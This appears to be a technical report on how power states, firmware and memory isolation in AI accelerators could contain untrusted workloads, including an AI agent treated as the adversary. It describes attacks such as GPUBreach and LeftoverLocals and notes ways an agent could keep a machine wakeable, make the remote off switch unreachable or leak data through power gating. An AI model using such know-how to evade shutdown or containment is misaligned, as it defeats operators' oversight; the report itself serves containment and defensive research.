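# Hardware Enforcement of Power and Isolation Boundaries for AI Accelerators Running Untrusted Workloads

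## Accelerators, untrusted workloads and the layers that can limit them

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. Others include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the neural processing units (NPUs) in phones and laptops. In a data centre, the accelerator receives work from the processor and operating system of an ordinary server, called the host. The operator is the organisation that runs the machine. The workload is all the programs and data that run on the accelerator, including a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and any code the model writes.

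Operators limit workloads by capping power, keeping customers out of each other's memory, putting idle chips to sleep, and sometimes cutting power entirely. Some of these limits are built into circuits that nobody can alter after manufacture, while others are in software that a program might rewrite. Where a limit is implemented matters little for a well-behaved workload, but for an AI system that can write and run code, it determines whether an operator who sees a sleeping or idle accelerator can conclude that the workload has stopped.

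### Inside an accelerator server

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a typical current machine. It holds eight GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, plus two Intel processors with 2 TB of their own, and it draws about 14.5 kW. The larger Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, connects 72 GPUs in one rack so closely that software can treat them as one accelerator.

A GPU does its arithmetic in compute units, small processors that all work at once; a Rubin GPU has 224. The weights are stored in memory inside the same package as the chip so that the compute units can read them quickly (at up to 22 TB per second on Rubin). Copy engines, separate circuits on the chip, move data between this memory and the host's. Fast links connect the GPUs to each other, and slower ones connect them to the host and the network cards. On the DGX B300, the network cards connect directly to the GPUs, so an operator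 checking for data leaving would have to monitor more than the host's processor.

Each GPU also contains small processors that customers never program. RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025) puts the count at 10 to 40 per NVIDIA chip, with power management and security among their jobs. The most important one here is the GPU System Processor (GSP), which has full access to everything in the GPU. It runs firmware, meaning software stored on or loaded into a device's own small processors. The host sends the GSP a request, and the GSP's firmware sets the GPU's control registers, instead of the host setting them one by one. Much of what people call hardware control of a GPU is therefore done by a program running on a processor inside the chip.

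On the host, a driver with two parts manages the GPU. The kernel driver runs with the operating system's full privileges. It allocates GPU memory and writes the page tables, which determine what memory each program can access. The user-space driver runs inside the customer's program, with only that program's privileges, and turns the program's requests into GPU commands.

The management controller is a separate small computer on the server board with its own network port. An administrator can use it to switch the server on or off, force a reset or install new firmware, according to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists power capping among the functions of the controller's remote interface. The controller can run while the rest of the server is off. The DGX B300, for example, needs three of its twelve power supplies to boot, and with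 fewer than three working, only the controller is available.

### One request through the machine

When someone sends a question to a chatbot, the request reaches a network card, and software on the host queues it and picks a GPU that holds a copy of the model. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes the usual division of labour, in which ordinary processors handle queues, data transfers and caches, while GPUs do most of the computing. The host turns the text into tokens (numbers that stand for fragments of words), which go into GPU memory.

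*Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) traces how the work then reaches the GPU. The user-space driver writes commands into a buffer and adds an entry pointing to that buffer to a queue. It then writes to the "doorbell", a register on the GPU that signals new work. A fetch engine on the GPU reads the queue entry, collects the commands and passes them to the compute units or the copy engines. When the work is done, the GPU writes an agreed value to memory to signal that the host can read the result. For a chatbot, the result is the next token of the answer, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends. If the model's output calls for a database lookup, software on the host carries it out and feeds the result back in as more input.

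The kernel driver sets up the program's access to the doorbell beforehand. From then on, each launch goes straight from the customer's program to the GPU without involving the driver, which saves time. By default, the operating system therefore doesn't examine individual launches. Yan and colleagues had to modify the kernel driver and set a trap on the doorbell before they could capture the commands.

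### Three workloads an operator might not trust

A hostile tenant is a customer whose program tries to read or damage what belongs to others on the same machine. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by such a program, running without special privileges. The program used Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, to alter the GPU's page tables, and from there it took full control of the host. The attack worked even with the host's IOMMU switched on, which is the hardware that decides which parts of host memory a device may read or write. The GPU was an RTX A6000, a common workstation model, with memory error correction off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rent out such GPUs with error correction off by default. The largest data-centre GPUs use a different type of memory, on which nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer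 attack when the paper was written.

Tampered software is a program that the operator has good reason to run but that somebody has changed. The customer may be honest. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues altered the machine code of a standard NVIDIA maths library while it was in GPU memory, and the accuracy of models that relied on it fell from as much as 80% to zero. Checking the library's files on disk would not have revealed the change.

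The third possibility is that the AI system itself is the adversary. Mickens and colleagues design for an attacker that is a deployed model and may try, by accident or on purpose, to escape its enclosure. How much such a model could do to the hardware depends heavily on what it can run.

In the earlier chatbot request, people at the chip maker and the model company wrote every instruction that the compute units executed. The weights and the user's words were data, which affected the numbers produced and the length of the answer but could not add an instruction. A model in that position can reach the machine only indirectly, through a bug that an odd input triggers in someone else's program, or by getting a person or host software to act on its output.

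An agent that writes and launches code chooses which instructions run, but often only on ordinary processors (CPUs). NVIDIA sells racks of 256 CPUs for running agents' code. Each rack can hold more than 22,500 sandboxes (walled-off environments for running code) at once, and code in a sandbox need not use an accelerator. But an agent whose job is to train models or speed up GPU programs needs a GPU. Once it has permission to launch its own GPU programs, it has the same access that the attacker in *GPUBreach* started with, and nothing in the hardware distinguishes it from a hostile tenant.

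The same model can be in either position, depending on which tools the operator connects to it. An agent's model may run on one accelerator while the code it wrote runs on another machine, so stopping one does not by itself stop the other.

### Layers of enforcement and the trusted computing base

An operator can place a limit at several depths in the machine.

| Layer | Example of a limit | What could undo it |
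|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule that an agent may use only one GPU | Anyone with the rights to change the setting, or who ignores the rule |
| Driver | Page tables that keep programs out of each other's memory | Code that gains the operating system's privileges |
| Firmware | A power cap that the management controller applies | Replacement firmware, or a bug in the existing firmware |
| Fixed hardware | A circuit that checks every memory access | A physical fault, or control of the settings the circuit reads |
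| Physical disconnection | An open circuit breaker, an unplugged network cable | Someone who reconnects it |

A limit is reliable only if the workload cannot change the layers that enforce it. A workload that gains control of the host's operating system can rewrite the driver, which defeats the driver's limits and any policy that relies on the driver for enforcement. A limit in a circuit below the driver can still hold, provided the driver cannot override it. An open breaker keeps the power off even if the workload controls both the operating system and the driver.

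That proviso matters because fixed hardware very often enforces rules that software wrote, so "hardware-enforced" means little unless one knows who can write the settings. The GPU's memory management unit is a circuit that checks each access against the page tables, but those tables sit in ordinary GPU memory and the kernel driver fills them in. In the attack by Lin and colleagues, the circuit worked correctly throughout, but it was checking accesses against page tables that the attacker had altered. The attacker also never needed to touch memory that the IOMMU was guarding, because the driver had deliberately given the GPU write access to some of the driver's own data on the host and acted on that data without enough checking.

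The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms in a computer system that enforce a security policy. Each security guarantee has its own TCB, and all of it has to work for the guarantee to hold. For the guarantee that one GPU program cannot read another's memory, the TCB includes the kernel driver, the GSP's firmware and the memory management unit. After *GPUBreach*, it also has to include the memory cells, because the page tables are reliable only if the bits that store them are.

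What an operator must trust to be sure a server is off depends on how they switched it off. An operator who uses the management controller relies on its firmware, accounts and network connection, and may also rely on the host. NVIDIA's instructions for the DGX B300 show an administrator changing the controller's network address from the server's own command line, so a workload that took over the host might be able to make the remote off switch unreachable. This is an inference from two separate facts; Lin and colleagues did not test it. An operator who cuts power at the breaker has to trust little beyond the breaker and the wiring.

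Cutting the power to a DGX B300 at the breaker, however, stops eight GPUs and every customer's workload on them, and no breaker can allocate half of a GPU's memory to a workload. The upper layers can distinguish between workloads, which is why operators use them despite their weaknesses. Many real controls also span more than one layer in the table. Power gating, for example, uses a circuit to cut the supply to one block of a chip, but the command to do so may come from firmware.

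### Protecting the workload and protecting everyone else

Much of the recent security engineering in accelerators has gone into confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide a workload's data from the machine's own operator. This protection does not keep a dangerous workload from getting out.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examined NVIDIA's version on the H100 GPU. In its threat model, the adversary is whoever controls the host, and may run the operating system, use the management controller, try to replace the GPU's firmware or detach the GPU. The customer's virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated on the host, is trusted, along with everything inside it. Containment reverses these roles, because the workload is the adversary and the operator and everyone else need protection from it.

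Gu and colleagues read through the whole window of control registers that the H100 exposes to the host. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. With confidential computing on, 0.02% did, and 99.78% returned zero. The host also can't see the protected part of GPU memory. This protects a hospital that rents GPUs from a cloud company, but an operator who wants to know what an AI agent is doing on the chip loses most ways of finding out. Mickens and colleagues propose the reverse, a containment machine that could halt a model and inspect all of its state.

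In the confidential set-up, the kernel driver also runs inside the customer's virtual machine, which holds the privileges needed to configure the GPU. If the workload is an agent with administrator rights in that virtual machine, the agent controls the whole driver layer, and the operator is left with firmware, fixed hardware and whatever it controls from outside.

Confidential mode restricts the workload in one respect. Compute units that work on protected memory cannot reach memory outside it, and the copy engines encrypt whatever leaves. This keeps the host from reading the data but does not stop the workload from sending it, encrypted, to its own virtual machine and from there to the internet. Attestation, in which a device signs a statement of the firmware and settings it is running, could be useful to both sides, though it would not reveal what code an agent writes afterwards.

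The operator can still stop the machine. Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing does not guarantee availability, and that whoever controls the host can deny service at will. This is a gap in a paying customer's protection, but it is the most useful control the operator has left for containment. It is hard to know when to use it, because the evidence that a workload has gone wrong may be in memory the operator cannot read.

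NVIDIA's newest platform, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing to the entire rack, so that models and data stay hidden even from the cloud provider. The rack also contains a separate infrastructure processor, BlueField-4, which runs networking, storage and security services independently of the host's software. An operator of the rack could therefore control the network and storage around a workload without being able to see its models or data.

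## Power states: what is switched off and who switches it

An operator who cannot read a workload's memory still supplies its power. An accelerator and its server have a range of low-power states between fully on and fully off. Each state turns off some parts and leaves others running, and software usually controls when a chip enters and leaves it.

### Where a chip's power goes

Engineers estimate the power of a digital chip with a short equation:

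P = αCV²f + VI

The first term, αCV²f, is switching power. Wires and transistors take in charge each time they change from 0 to 1, and their total capacitance, C, is the amount they take in per volt. Charging all of them to the supply voltage V draws CV² of energy. The clock, a signal that keeps the chip's circuits in step, ticks f times a second, and an average tick charges only a fraction α of the capacitance, so the power drawn is αCV²f.

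The second term is leakage, also known as static power. Transistors pass a small current, I, even when they are off, so a chip with voltage across it uses power even if none of its bits change.

The usual ways of saving power act on different parts of this equation. Clock gating stops the clock to a circuit, which removes its switching power but not its leakage. Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS) lowers V and f together, because transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. Switching power is proportional to V²f, so cutting both by 20% reduces it to 0.8³, or about 51%, while the chip runs at 80% of its speed. But a job then takes 25% longer and the chip leaks the whole time, so below some speed, slowing down further stops saving energy. Power gating cuts the supply to a block of the chip, which brings V and therefore both terms to zero. The block also loses its contents unless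 the designer has arranged to keep them.

### Inside the circuits

The clock reaches a chip's registers (small stores that hold values between clock ticks) through a branching tree of wires. A clock gate is a switch that can stop the clock on one branch of that tree. A latch lets the gate open and close only between ticks, because a shortened tick could leave wrong values in the registers. Registers beyond a closed gate still have power and keep their values, so the circuit resumes where it stopped when the gate opens.

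Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS) needs a voltage regulator and an adjustable clock generator. To speed a chip up, the controller raises the voltage before the clock frequency. To slow it down, the controller lowers the frequency before the voltage. If the clock is too fast for the voltage, signals arrive late and the chip computes wrong results, which an attacker can provoke on purpose. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that a GPU takes between 1 and 500 milliseconds to change frequency.

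Power gating is more involved. Its main component is the sleep transistor, a switch in series with the block's supply. *ReGate* (Xue and Huang, 2025) describes the two usual positions for this switch, a "header" between the supply and the block and a "footer" between the block and ground. Opening either one stops nearly all the current.

When a block loses power, its output wires drift to voltages that are neither a clear 0 nor a clear 1, which disrupts neighbouring blocks. Designers therefore put isolation cells on those wires to hold each at a fixed value while the block is off. If some of the block's contents must survive, they use retention registers, which have a small second store on a supply that stays on.

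To switch the block off, a controller stops its clock, copies the important values into the retention stores, turns on the isolation cells and opens the sleep transistor. To wake it, the controller closes the transistor, waits for the voltage to settle, resets the block, restores the saved values, releases the isolation cells and restarts the clock. A sudden rush of current would make the voltage dip for nearby circuits, so designers often close the transistor in stages, which adds to the wake-up delay.

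On-chip memory can also stay at a reduced voltage instead of being switched off. This reduces leakage while the cells keep their data, but they must return to full voltage before anything can read them.

Switching a block off and on also uses energy, so gating saves energy only if the block stays idle for longer than its break-even time. Much of the engineering therefore goes into predicting how long a block will stay idle.

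### Power gating in an AI chip

Xue and Huang estimated how much energy an AI chip could save this way by simulating chips modelled on four generations of Google's TPUs, running language models, recommendation systems and image generators. Assuming the chips have work 60% of the time, between 17% and 32% of the total energy went to chips that were on but had no job. When the chips were busy, 30% to 72% of their energy was static, because few jobs use every part of a chip at once. In the most arithmetic-heavy jobs, for example, the external memory was idle 85% of the time on average.

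ReGate switches components off in different ways, depending on how each one idles. The matrix unit is a 128 by 128 grid of small processing elements that data moves through diagonally. A one-bit signal runs just ahead of the data and wakes each element just before it is needed. Once the data has passed, the element shuts down everything except the register that holds its weight. The external memory controller and the links between chips have long idle periods, so a simple idle detector is enough for them. The vector units, which do the arithmetic other than matrix multiplication, have idle periods that vary with the program. For these units and the on-chip memory, the compiler (the software that translates a program into the chip's instructions) works out the idle periods in advance and inserts a new instruction, *setpm*, that sets the power mode.

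| Component | Delay to switch on or off (clock cycles) | Break-even time (clock cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| One processing element | 1 | 47 |
| Whole matrix unit | 10 | 469 |
| Vector unit | 2 | 32 |
| On-chip memory segment, data kept | 4 | 41 |
| On-chip memory segment, data lost | 10 | 82 |
| External memory controller | 60 | 412 |
| Links between chips | 60 | 459 |

The newest TPU they modelled runs at 1.75 GHz, so 60 cycles last about 34 nanoseconds. Monitoring software that reads a chip's power once a second, as Lei and colleagues' did, would not detect any of this.

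In simulation, ReGate saved between 8.5% and 32.8% of the energy used by busy chips, averaging 15.5%. It slowed programs by less than 0.5% and added 3.3% to the chip's area. Xue and Huang tested the control logic on a reprogrammable chip and found that the simulator's timing closely matched that of real TPUs, but nobody has built a chip with ReGate in it. The savings depend on how well the sleep transistors block current. With the leakiest transistors Xue and Huang considered, the savings fell to between 4.6% and 16.4%.

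For an operator who distrusts the workload, the more important result is that the program can control the power switches. *Setpm* is an ordinary program instruction that can override the hardware's own policy, and any operation sent to a sleeping component wakes it. An agent that wrote its own code for such a chip would therefore control much of the chip's power gating, and the swings in power could leak information about what the agent was computing.

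Xue and Huang left the chip's management and control logic and its connection to the host permanently on because the chip needs them to operate. These and other peripheral circuits account for 39% to 46% of static energy. Even if every block that ReGate can gate were off, the chip could still receive a command to start again.

### What an idle data-centre GPU draws

GPUs already in data centres draw a good deal of power when idle. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured the power draw of three GPU models, first with no program connected and then with a CUDA context open. A context is the session a program must open with NVIDIA's software before it can use the GPU.

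| GPU | No context | Context open, no work | Rated maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 71.8 W | 121.7 W | 700 W |
| A100 | 53.7 W | 80.0 W | 300 W |
| L40S | 35.6 W | 102.1 W | 350 W |

Opening a context on the H100 raised the clock of its compute units from 345 to 1,980 MHz, and the clock stayed there although the GPU had no work. This fits the power equation, since a faster clock needs a higher voltage, which increases both leakage and the power that the clock's wiring uses.

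When Vadari varied the amount of memory the program filled from nothing to 72 GB, power changed by less than 1 W. Loading a model with 7 billion parameters gave the same result. This is because this type of memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a charge that slowly drains away, so the circuitry has to keep rewriting every row, whether the row holds part of a model or nothing useful. An operator can therefore tell from an H100's power reading that a program is probably connected, but not whether a model is in memory.

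Other measurements agree fairly well. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that idle H100s in the Kestrel supercomputer averaged 72.5 W. Vadari found that 14 H100s in production use averaged 74.7 W without a context and 145.5 W with one, so individual cards and servers differ by tens of watts. For NVIDIA's newer B200, Lei and colleagues report the energy used during a 44-second pause with a program loaded, which works out to roughly 220 W.

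Readings at idle can also be inaccurate. NVIDIA's release notes for its 580 driver series mention inaccurate sensors on certain idle B200 models, and a later release improved the modelling of idle GPUs to compensate.

Lei and colleagues recorded 756 GPUs in a university cluster every second for 31 days. In long jobs, the GPUs had a program loaded but did almost nothing for roughly a fifth of their running time, which accounted for 10.7% of the energy. In a separate test, the researchers extended the pause in work to 2,048 seconds, about 34 minutes, and neither the power draw nor the clock speed fell. They suspect NVIDIA keeps the clock speed high so that work can resume quickly. Their two prototypes for reducing the waste saved energy but made responses substantially slower.

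Their definition of idle suits a study of energy. A GPU counts as idle if its compute and memory activity stay below 5% and its traffic with the host and other GPUs stays below 1 GB per second. At just under that rate, a program could copy out Vadari's 14.9 GB test model in about 15 seconds while the GPU still counted as idle.

### From a sleeping device to a server without mains

All the GPUs in these measurements were idle but switched on. Two standards define deeper power states, one for devices on the PCI bus, which connects most accelerators to the host, and one for the whole computer.

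*PCI Power Management* (Wysocki, 2010) describes the device states as Linux uses them. D0 is full operation, D1 and D2 are optional intermediate states, and D3 has two forms that differ greatly in what remains reachable. In D3hot the device still has its supply voltage and must still respond when the host reads or writes its configuration registers, so the kernel (the core of the operating system) can put it to sleep and wake it by writing to one of them. The host cannot access the rest of the device's registers and memory. These rules cover only the host's access, not what the device's internal processors may do while it is in D3hot.

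In D3cold the supply voltage is removed. A command to the device cannot put it in this state, because something outside the device has to cut the power, usually platform firmware that the kernel calls. When the voltage returns, the device goes through a full power-on reset and starts from its default settings. A device in D3cold can send a wake signal only if it has a small auxiliary supply.

ACPI, the Advanced Configuration and Power Interface, is the power standard for the whole computer. The UEFI Forum's *Waking and Sleeping* defines its states from S1 to S5. In S1 the processors stop but no state is lost, and in S2 they also lose power. S3, or suspend-to-RAM, removes power from nearly everything except main memory, which goes into self-refresh, in which the memory chips rewrite their own rows so the rest of the machine can switch off. In S4 the operating system writes memory to disk,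 and then the memory can lose power too. S5, or "soft off", keeps no running state, but parts of the machine may still have power, and the UEFI Forum warns that the machine is not safe to take apart in this state.

Mechanical off, or G3, is the next state beyond these. According to Intel's *PCH and System Power States*, all power is off in this state except to the real-time clock, and no wake event is possible.

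| State | What can still run | What memory survives | Who commands entry | What can wake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle GPU with a program loaded (D0) | Everything; the compute units are waiting | All of it | Nobody; work stops arriving | Any new launch by the program |
| Gated blocks in a working chip | The rest of the chip and the host | Everything outside the blocks, and what they retain | An idle detector or the program | Any operation that needs the block |
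| Device in D3hot | The host, and the device's configuration registers | Depends on the device | The host's kernel | The kernel, or a wake signal from the device |
| Device in D3cold | The host | None on the device, unless its memory has a separate supply | The host's kernel, through platform firmware | Return of the supply, which the device can request only with auxiliary power |
| System suspend (S3) | The management controller | Main memory, in self-refresh | The operating system | Enabled devices, a clock alarm, the power button |
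| Hibernation (S4) | The management controller | A copy on disk | The operating system, sometimes through firmware | Enabled devices, a clock alarm, the power button |
| Server off on standby power (S5) | The management controller | Disks and flash only | The operating system or the management controller | The power button, a remote start, the management controller |
| Mains disconnected (G3) | Only the real-time clock | Disks and flash only | A person, or a switch outside the server | Nothing until the mains returns |

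In most rows of the table, entering the power state depends on the host's operating system, which Lin and colleagues' attack took over. Only the command in the last row comes entirely from outside the server.

NVIDIA's GPUs can enter a state something like D3cold while the rest of the computer runs. NVIDIA's *PCI-Express Runtime D3 (RTD3) Power Management* says that nothing can run on the GPU while it has no power. But in the most aggressive setting, the driver turns the GPU off when programs have not used it for a short while and turns it back on as soon as one does. The GPU's memory has its own power supply and normally stays in self-refresh if it holds more than 200 MB, so a loaded model would remain in memory while the GPU is off.

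This feature is of little use in a data centre. NVIDIA lists notebooks and desktops as supported and enables it by default only on fairly recent notebooks. A GPU also stays active while a CUDA application is running, and nearly all AI work on NVIDIA's hardware uses CUDA. This helps explain why idle data-centre GPUs draw tens of watts or more instead of almost none.

### What the driver saves and what runs on waking

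When a whole computer is suspended, the GPU is harder to suspend than the processor because its memory may hold many gigabytes of data that S3 does not preserve. According to Wysocki, Linux first freezes the running programs, then returns any sleeping PCI device to full operation so that its driver can prepare it for suspension.

For a long time, NVIDIA's driver by default saved only the essential parts of a GPU's memory and lost the rest. An older manual, NVIDIA's *Configuring Power Management Support*, explains that the host often had too little free memory to hold everything. Some programs rebuilt the missing data, and others crashed.

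According to NVIDIA's current manual, the driver can save all of a GPU's memory on suspend by writing it to an unnamed temporary file on the host, in */tmp* by default, and copy it back on resume. With the open-source version of the kernel driver, one setting makes this automatic. The manual recommends allowing space for all the GPUs' memory plus 5%. For the eight GPUs of a DGX B300, that would be about 2.4 TB, more than the server's main memory, so the file would have to be on a disk. After such a suspend, the model's weights and unfinished work would be in the host's file system, and the work could continue after resume.

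A lighter form of suspend, S0ix, keeps the computer nominally in its working state but turns most of it off. If less than 256 MB of the GPU's memory is in use, the driver copies the contents to main memory and switches the GPU's memory off. If more is in use, the memory stays in self-refresh while the rest of the GPU loses power. Almost any language model exceeds that limit, so its weights would stay in the GPU's memory.

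On waking, the GPU has to configure itself again before the driver can restore anything. *Device Initialization (devinit)*, part of the Linux kernel documentation for nova-core, a newer open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs, describes the script of register reads and writes that does this. The script sets the GPU's clocks, memory timing, thermal management and the order in which its parts receive power. It runs after every reset and when the machine suspends and resumes.

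The Power Management Unit (PMU), another of the small processors inside the GPU, typically runs the script. On Ampere GPUs, such as the A100, security firmware called FWSEC starts first, on the GSP. It loads the script's interpreter onto the PMU, which then runs the script with fewer privileges than FWSEC has. The interpreter and FWSEC are stored on the same memory chip. The host's driver has to wait until FWSEC signals that the initialisation is complete. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, boot code fixed in the chip checks the signature on firmware as privileged as FWSEC before that firmware runs.

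Software on the host usually controls when the GPU wakes, and firmware inside the GPU controls how it wakes. An operator who relies on a suspended GPU staying suspended therefore has to trust the host not to wake it, however good the signature check is.

### Designed to save energy

The UEFI Forum's *Introduction* to ACPI lists ACPI's goals as making power management practical on every kind of computer, moving decisions into the operating system, and letting hardware and software from different makers work together at a reasonable cost. It also states that ACPI contains no compliance requirements for platforms. Wysocki describes PCI power management as a way to save energy in exchange for reduced function or performance. Neither document addresses the possibility that running software might resist being put to sleep.

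ACPI does come close to guaranteeing that, in a sleeping state, the processors execute no instructions and devices do nothing except perhaps signal a wake-up. The operating system relies on this near-guarantee, but it does not cover how long the sleep lasts. Before the machine goes to sleep, the operating system sets an alarm for the next scheduled event, and one of the standard's examples is a calendar entry that runs an application.

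Programs can also influence how deeply a computer sleeps. The UEFI Forum gives the example of telephone-answering software that registers a requirement with the operating system that the computer be able to wake and take a call within one second. When the user presses the "off" button, the computer enters the deepest sleep that still allows this. An untrusted agent with the same privilege could keep a machine that looks switched off ready to resume work within a second.

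Linux handles individual devices similarly. According to Wysocki, it puts an idle PCI device into the lowest-power state from which the device can still send a wake-up signal, even if a deeper state would save more power.

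## Memory isolation on the accelerator

Two sets of tables, written by software and enforced by hardware, determine which memory a workload on an accelerator can reach. The GPU's page tables control every memory access a program makes, and the IOMMU's tables also control accesses from the GPU to host memory.

### From a program's address to a memory cell

Each GPU program uses its own range of virtual addresses, so the same address can refer to different physical locations in two programs. The GPU divides its memory into pages of 4 KB, 64 KB or 2 MB, and page tables record which physical page holds the data for each virtual page.

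When a compute unit needs one of a model's weights, it sends the weight's virtual address to the memory management unit (MMU), which first checks a small cache of recent translations. If the address isn't there, the MMU works down through four or five levels of the program's page tables, using a different part of the address as an index at each level. Each upper-level entry contains the location of the next table, and the bottom entry contains the number of the physical page. The MMU combines this number with the last part of the address, and the memory controller opens the row of cells that holds the weight. If the address has no valid entry, the MMU raises a fault instead.

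The bottom-level page table entry is 8 or 16 bytes long and holds the page number, a read-only flag, a privilege flag and two bits that show whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host's. *GPUBreach* (Lin et al.) found that the kernel driver, which writes these entries, groups the page tables into 2 MB blocks of GPU memory. The first block is well away from any program's data, but once it fills, the driver takes the next one from the same pool as ordinary data. A page table can then sit in a row of memory cells next to a row that an untrusted program controls.

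### From the GPU to the host's memory

If the location bits in a GPU page table entry indicate host memory, the request leaves the GPU over the bus. If the IOMMU is off, the address in the request is a physical address in host memory, and the GPU's page tables are the only check on it. If the IOMMU is on, it identifies the device that sent the request, finds that device's table in host memory, and uses the table to translate the address and check whether the device may read or write there. The IOMMU blocks the request if no entry in the table permits it.

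The host's kernel writes these tables, mostly at the request of drivers. When NVIDIA's driver needs the GPU to read a buffer, it requests a mapping and the kernel adds the entry. On a server that runs virtual machines, the hypervisor (the software that manages them) restricts a GPU assigned to one virtual machine to that machine's memory. A customer who controls the whole driver inside the virtual machine still cannot change that limit.

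The IOMMU normally applies one table to the whole GPU, so it can't isolate two programs on the same GPU from each other. It also checks a write's destination but not its contents, a limitation that *GPUBreach* exploited.

Many machines lack even this protection. Most versions of the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC, leave the IOMMU off for compatibility and speed, according to *Новые Rowhammer-атаки работают против машин с видеокартами Nvidia* (2026), a report in the Russian computer-security magazine Хакер.

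The GPU's page tables also change while a program runs. NVIDIA's unified memory gives the CPU and GPU one shared range of addresses, and the driver moves pages to whichever one is using them. When the GPU's memory is full, the driver moves the least recently used pages to host memory. A program can therefore cause many page-table changes by choosing which memory to access. *PAGE404* (2026) describes an attack that breaks GPU isolation through a hardware-assisted form of page migration.

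### Sharing one GPU

Programs that share a GPU usually take turns running for short slices of time, but all their data can stay in GPU memory throughout. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service instead runs work from several programs at the same time on different compute units. In both arrangements, page tables are the main barrier between one customer's data and another's, and different customers' data can be in adjacent rows of memory cells.

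Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature of data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, divides the chip more thoroughly. An administrator can split one GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own compute units and share of memory. Each partition also has its own path between the two, made up of ports on the chip's internal network, banks of the large shared cache, and memory controllers. A busy program in one partition therefore can't push another partition's data out of the cache or use up its memory bandwidth. Page tables still separate programs inside a partition. The administrator can also divide a partition's compute units among several programs, which then share the partition's memory.

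Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) partitions share the chip's power supply, cooling, link to the host and GPU System Processor (GSP), whose firmware manages the whole GPU. Researchers have found side channels between partitions through shared circuits. An operator can't stop the workload in one partition by cutting that partition's power, and has to end the program or delete the partition through software.

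### What the last workload left behind

Page tables control which program can currently read a page, but they don't erase the data its previous user left there, so something else must clear the page before the next program gets it. Lin and colleagues observed that NVIDIA's software fills freed GPU memory with zeros.

Accelerators also have small, fast memories next to the compute units, called local memory or scratchpads. Programs use them for intermediate results, and some chips did not clear them between programs. In 2024 Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf published LeftoverLocals, an attack that exploited this. The attacking program read local memory it had never written to and found data from earlier programs, including enough of a language model's working data to reconstruct its answers. Feng, Feng and colleagues note in *sNPU* that the flaw affected chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm.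 The remedy is to clear local memory before another program can use it.

Leftover data also matters for containment, because an AI workload that an operator stopped and restarted could in principle read notes from its earlier run if nobody had wiped the memory in between.

Wiping protects data only after the workload has finished with it. In one *GPUBreach* experiment, secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library were in GPU memory for less than a millisecond before the software erased them. Lin and colleagues, who already controlled the page tables, still read them. Copying all of the GPU's memory would have taken more than ten seconds, but copying 2 MB took 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds, and the freshly zeroed pages showed where the keys were likely to appear.

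### Hardware that starts from no access

Two research designs put the checks in hardware around the accelerator and leave less of the software in a position to override them.

The sNPU design is for the NPUs built into phone chips, which share the phone's main memory. According to Feng and colleagues, one smartphone maker's existing approach uses a single bit to mark the entire NPU as secure or not secure. The NPU can then handle only one kind of work at a time, and the phone has to clear the NPU's contents at every switch. The whole NPU driver also has to move into the phone's protected software environment, which adds a large, complicated program to the trusted computing base.

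In sNPU, a circuit called the Guarder checks the NPU's accesses to main memory. An ordinary IOMMU translates addresses page by page, which Feng and colleagues estimate reduces an NPU's performance by as much as 15% to 20%. But a neural network reads its data in large rectangular tiles, in a predictable order, so the Guarder can check a whole tile instead of each small request. A second component, the Isolator, separates tasks inside the NPU, in the scratchpad and on the network between cores. This protects against the kind of leak that LeftoverLocals exploited. Encrypting main memory would not prevent such a leak, because data inside the NPU is unencrypted. The third component, the Monitor, is a small trusted program that makes the essential security checks, so the design does not need to trust the driver, the scheduler or the compiler.

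Feng and colleagues built a prototype on a reprogrammable chip. The checks did not slow it down measurably and added less than 1% to its hardware. Their threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks.

M3 is stricter about communication. In *A Trust-minimized Platform for Secure AI Accelerator Integration*, Pauls, Haas and Verma describe a chip made of separate tiles, each with a processor or an accelerator and some local memory. Every tile connects to the rest of the chip through a Trusted Communication Unit, a circuit that blocks all messages and memory accesses except those on channels the operating system has opened. The operating system is a microkernel (one kept as small as possible) that runs on its own tile and can later close a channel it has opened.

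One example is a home voice assistant. One accelerator turns speech into text and can access only the microphone data. Another works out what the speaker wants and receives only the text. If the speech accelerator were malicious, it could corrupt the text, but it would have no channel to the calendar or the internet.

The accelerator in the M3 prototype performs 32 billion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what a data-centre GPU does. Pauls and colleagues laid out an 11-tile chip in which the communication unit took up 7.7% of the accelerator's tile. They reported area and layout but no attempts to break the design's isolation.

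sNPU protects a confidential task from its neighbours, while M3 treats any tile as a possible attacker, which is closer to what an operator of an untrusted AI system needs. Neither design removes software from the decision. If the M3 microkernel opens the wrong channel, the hardware will enforce that mistake faithfully. A microkernel is at least far smaller than a GPU driver, and M3's accelerator has no page tables of its own that decide what it may reach outside its tile.

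### Flipping bits from the next row

Rowhammer works because opening a row of memory cells drains a little charge from the rows beside it. The GDDR6 memory on many NVIDIA cards refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds, so an attacker has to open a row enough times in that period to flip a bit in a neighbouring row.

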